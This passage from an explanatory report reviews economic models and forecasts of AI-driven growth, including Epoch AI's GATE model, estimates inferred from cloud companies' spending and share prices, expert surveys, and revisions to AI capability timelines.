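American capital of all kinds is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, so each dollar of capital corresponds to about 29 cents of output a year. If owners reinvested 40 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by 6.4 percent a year (0.40 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05). Full automation would therefore lead to 18 percent growth only if machines produced twice as much per dollar or owners reinvested much more.

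Fast growth starts at different times in the two scenarios but reaches nearly the same rate. In the five-year scenario, output grows about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. In the main scenario, wages fall by about 85 percent because people then compete with machines for every task.

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, also models how AI is built. It has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second uses effective compute to determine the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates total output, part of which is reinvested in chips and research.

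Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model includes bottlenecks, with a default elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use.

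Growth in GATE is extraordinarily fast even while people still do most tasks, mainly because automation happens so quickly in the model. With an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited AI output on 30 percent of the economy's work would raise total output by about 73 percent if nobody changed jobs. That gain would mean growth of 20 percent a year over three years, but less than 2 percent a year over thirty.

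That speed depends on investment. In GATE, a benevolent planner decides how much to invest, weighing all of society's future consumption and, in the basic version, knowing exactly how AI will develop. Cunningham notes that this planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 65 times the total capital expenditure of the five largest cloud companies that year. Real companies don't know how well AI will work, and much of the benefit of their research goes to others. The basic version omits both of these obstacles to investment, but users can switch them on.

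GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, which is probably harder to automate. These simplifications tend to raise its growth forecasts, while leaving out all technical progress unrelated to AI tends to lower them.

Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying of American growth in the coming decade, "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth". Erdil said that GATE gives this result for some reasonable inputs, but he expected such growth to take longer and pointed to uncertainty about the model. The 30 percent is therefore better read as a result of GATE's assumptions than as a forecast. In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, also of Epoch AI, extended current trends and projected growth of about 10 percent a year by 2035.

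### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle don't expect to lose money on their data centers, the amount they build shows how productive they think AI has become. The inference has four steps:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
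2. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity multiplies by B, the companies need B × $620 billion of equipment.
3. To reach that level in 2024 and replace what wears out through 2027, they have to spend $620 billion × (1.75 × B − 0.75).
4. Their actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

The 2.7 is less certain than it looks. It falls to 2.3 if equipment lasts six years instead of four, or to 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches 2026.

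Before the boom, the AI sector in this model produced 3.1 percent of US output. Multiplying that by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP, which is all the growth that follows from the companies' spending. The larger figures come from also assuming a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and again in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to express the greatest possible uncertainty.

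| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI-sector productivity multiplied by | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 | 58% | 39% |

The GDP figures are totals for seven years. Even 58 percent amounts to 6.8 percent a year, far below GATE's result.

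AI's share starts at 3.1 percent in this model because the "AI sector" includes everything the five companies invested in before the boom, even Amazon's warehouses. It is therefore not comparable with the share of about 1 percent that other measures gave for 2026. The model also adds AI's output to the rest of the economy at fixed prices. If AI gets cheaper as it becomes more productive, its share of spending will rise less than its output does.

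The inference fails if the companies are wrong about AI, because spending shows only what managers believe. In 2000, the same method would have indicated a productivity jump in telecommunications. If customers won't pay for much more AI, the investments lose money, share prices fall and some companies may be unable to pay their debts. Companies would then cut investment, and the added growth would shrink or disappear.

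The companies could also be right about AI but build too much, because each hopes to win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so competition alone doesn't explain the result. But if some of the companies fail, less equipment ends up in use and GDP gains less. The estimates could also be too low, since cautious managers may invest less than AI's prospects justify.

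### What financial markets imply

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026, yearly dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 1.06 percent of share prices. They assume that investors require a return of about 8 percent a year after inflation. Dividends provide about 1 percentage point of that, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. If the AI sector's output jumps to 2.7 times its previous level, it grows by 170 percent, so a 4 percent chance of such a jump each year gives average growth of about 7 percent (0.04 × 1.7).

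This attributes all expected dividend growth to AI, although the index covers the whole economy. If dividends would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, the chance of a jump falls to 3 percent. The 8 percent return also includes an assumed 5-point reward for the risk of owning shares. With a reward of 3 points, expected growth would be about 5 percent even before subtracting ordinary growth. Share prices are consistent with optimism about AI, but they don't imply a particular growth forecast.

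The lack of a sharp rise in interest rates is weak evidence against a coming AI boom. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates if they foresee a boom. But uncertainty about the boom makes people save more as a precaution, which pushes rates back down. In one version of the model, the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan is 3.6 percent without AI, 3.8 percent in the moderate scenario and 4.2 percent in the singularity scenario. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide differences this small. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which would lower the rates governments pay.

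### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

Cunningham finds that many economists' forecasts assume no further progress in AI. The IMF's forecast, for example, reuses Acemoglu's figures of 23 and 27 percent, and Penn Wharton's also starts from the 23 percent figure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that low estimates are based only on recent models such as GPT-4, while high ones assume AI that can do almost any intellectual task. If assumptions about AI progress are the main reason forecasts differ, economists should raise theirs sharply once they accept that AI will keep improving.

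In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this by surveying economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. They described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked for growth forecasts under each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

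The median forecast in every group surveyed was growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2030, half a point above typical official forecasts. Economists expected 3.5 percent under rapid progress, a scenario they gave a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast would rise by only about a point. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

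This counts against Cunningham's explanation of why experts disagree, but not against the finding about published forecasts, because a calculation can leave out future progress even if its author expects some. The economists surveyed cited slow adoption, limited infrastructure and the historical record as reasons for caution. The first two could keep growth low. The historical record is weaker evidence about the rapid scenario, because no earlier technology could do most of what people do.

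AI Frontiers suggests watching wages to see which side is right. If copywriters' pay falls while the pay of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up, AI is automating only the easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is also automating the hard ones.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that from 2002 to 2024 it did so only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, even though computers improved enormously over those years. Kurzweil later explained that GDP misses most of the value of digital products, many of which are free. The foundation replies that GDP could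 then miss the value of more advanced AI too, so Kurzweil's defense gives no reason to expect faster measured growth.

By early January 2026, Elon Musk had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027. Based on growth since late 2020, the foundation estimates that a quarter with 10 percent annualized growth would fall well outside the normal range, but one with 5 percent would not. By that standard, the 4.3 percent growth in the third quarter of 2026 is not evidence of an AI-driven boom.

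Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too slow than too fast. In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman discussed whether AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, within five years, and one of them would not have been surprised if it did. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026. Researchers' own forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. But the researchers expected full automation of labor only in 2116, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. So large a gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the surveys word the question.

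The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the first year had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Data up to July 2026 raised this to about 75 percent.

By its own account, the group's later forecasts were too cautious. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. METR then estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speedup.

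Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

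The size of the error is a reason to distrust the model, and the group has not settled on an explanation. Some of the new dates come from the same model, using only the runs that fit METR's estimate. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on the model alone. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3-fold, in which case AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

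Economic growth would be hard to predict even with a correct forecast of AI's abilities. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 even though AI does less than half of today's cognitive work.
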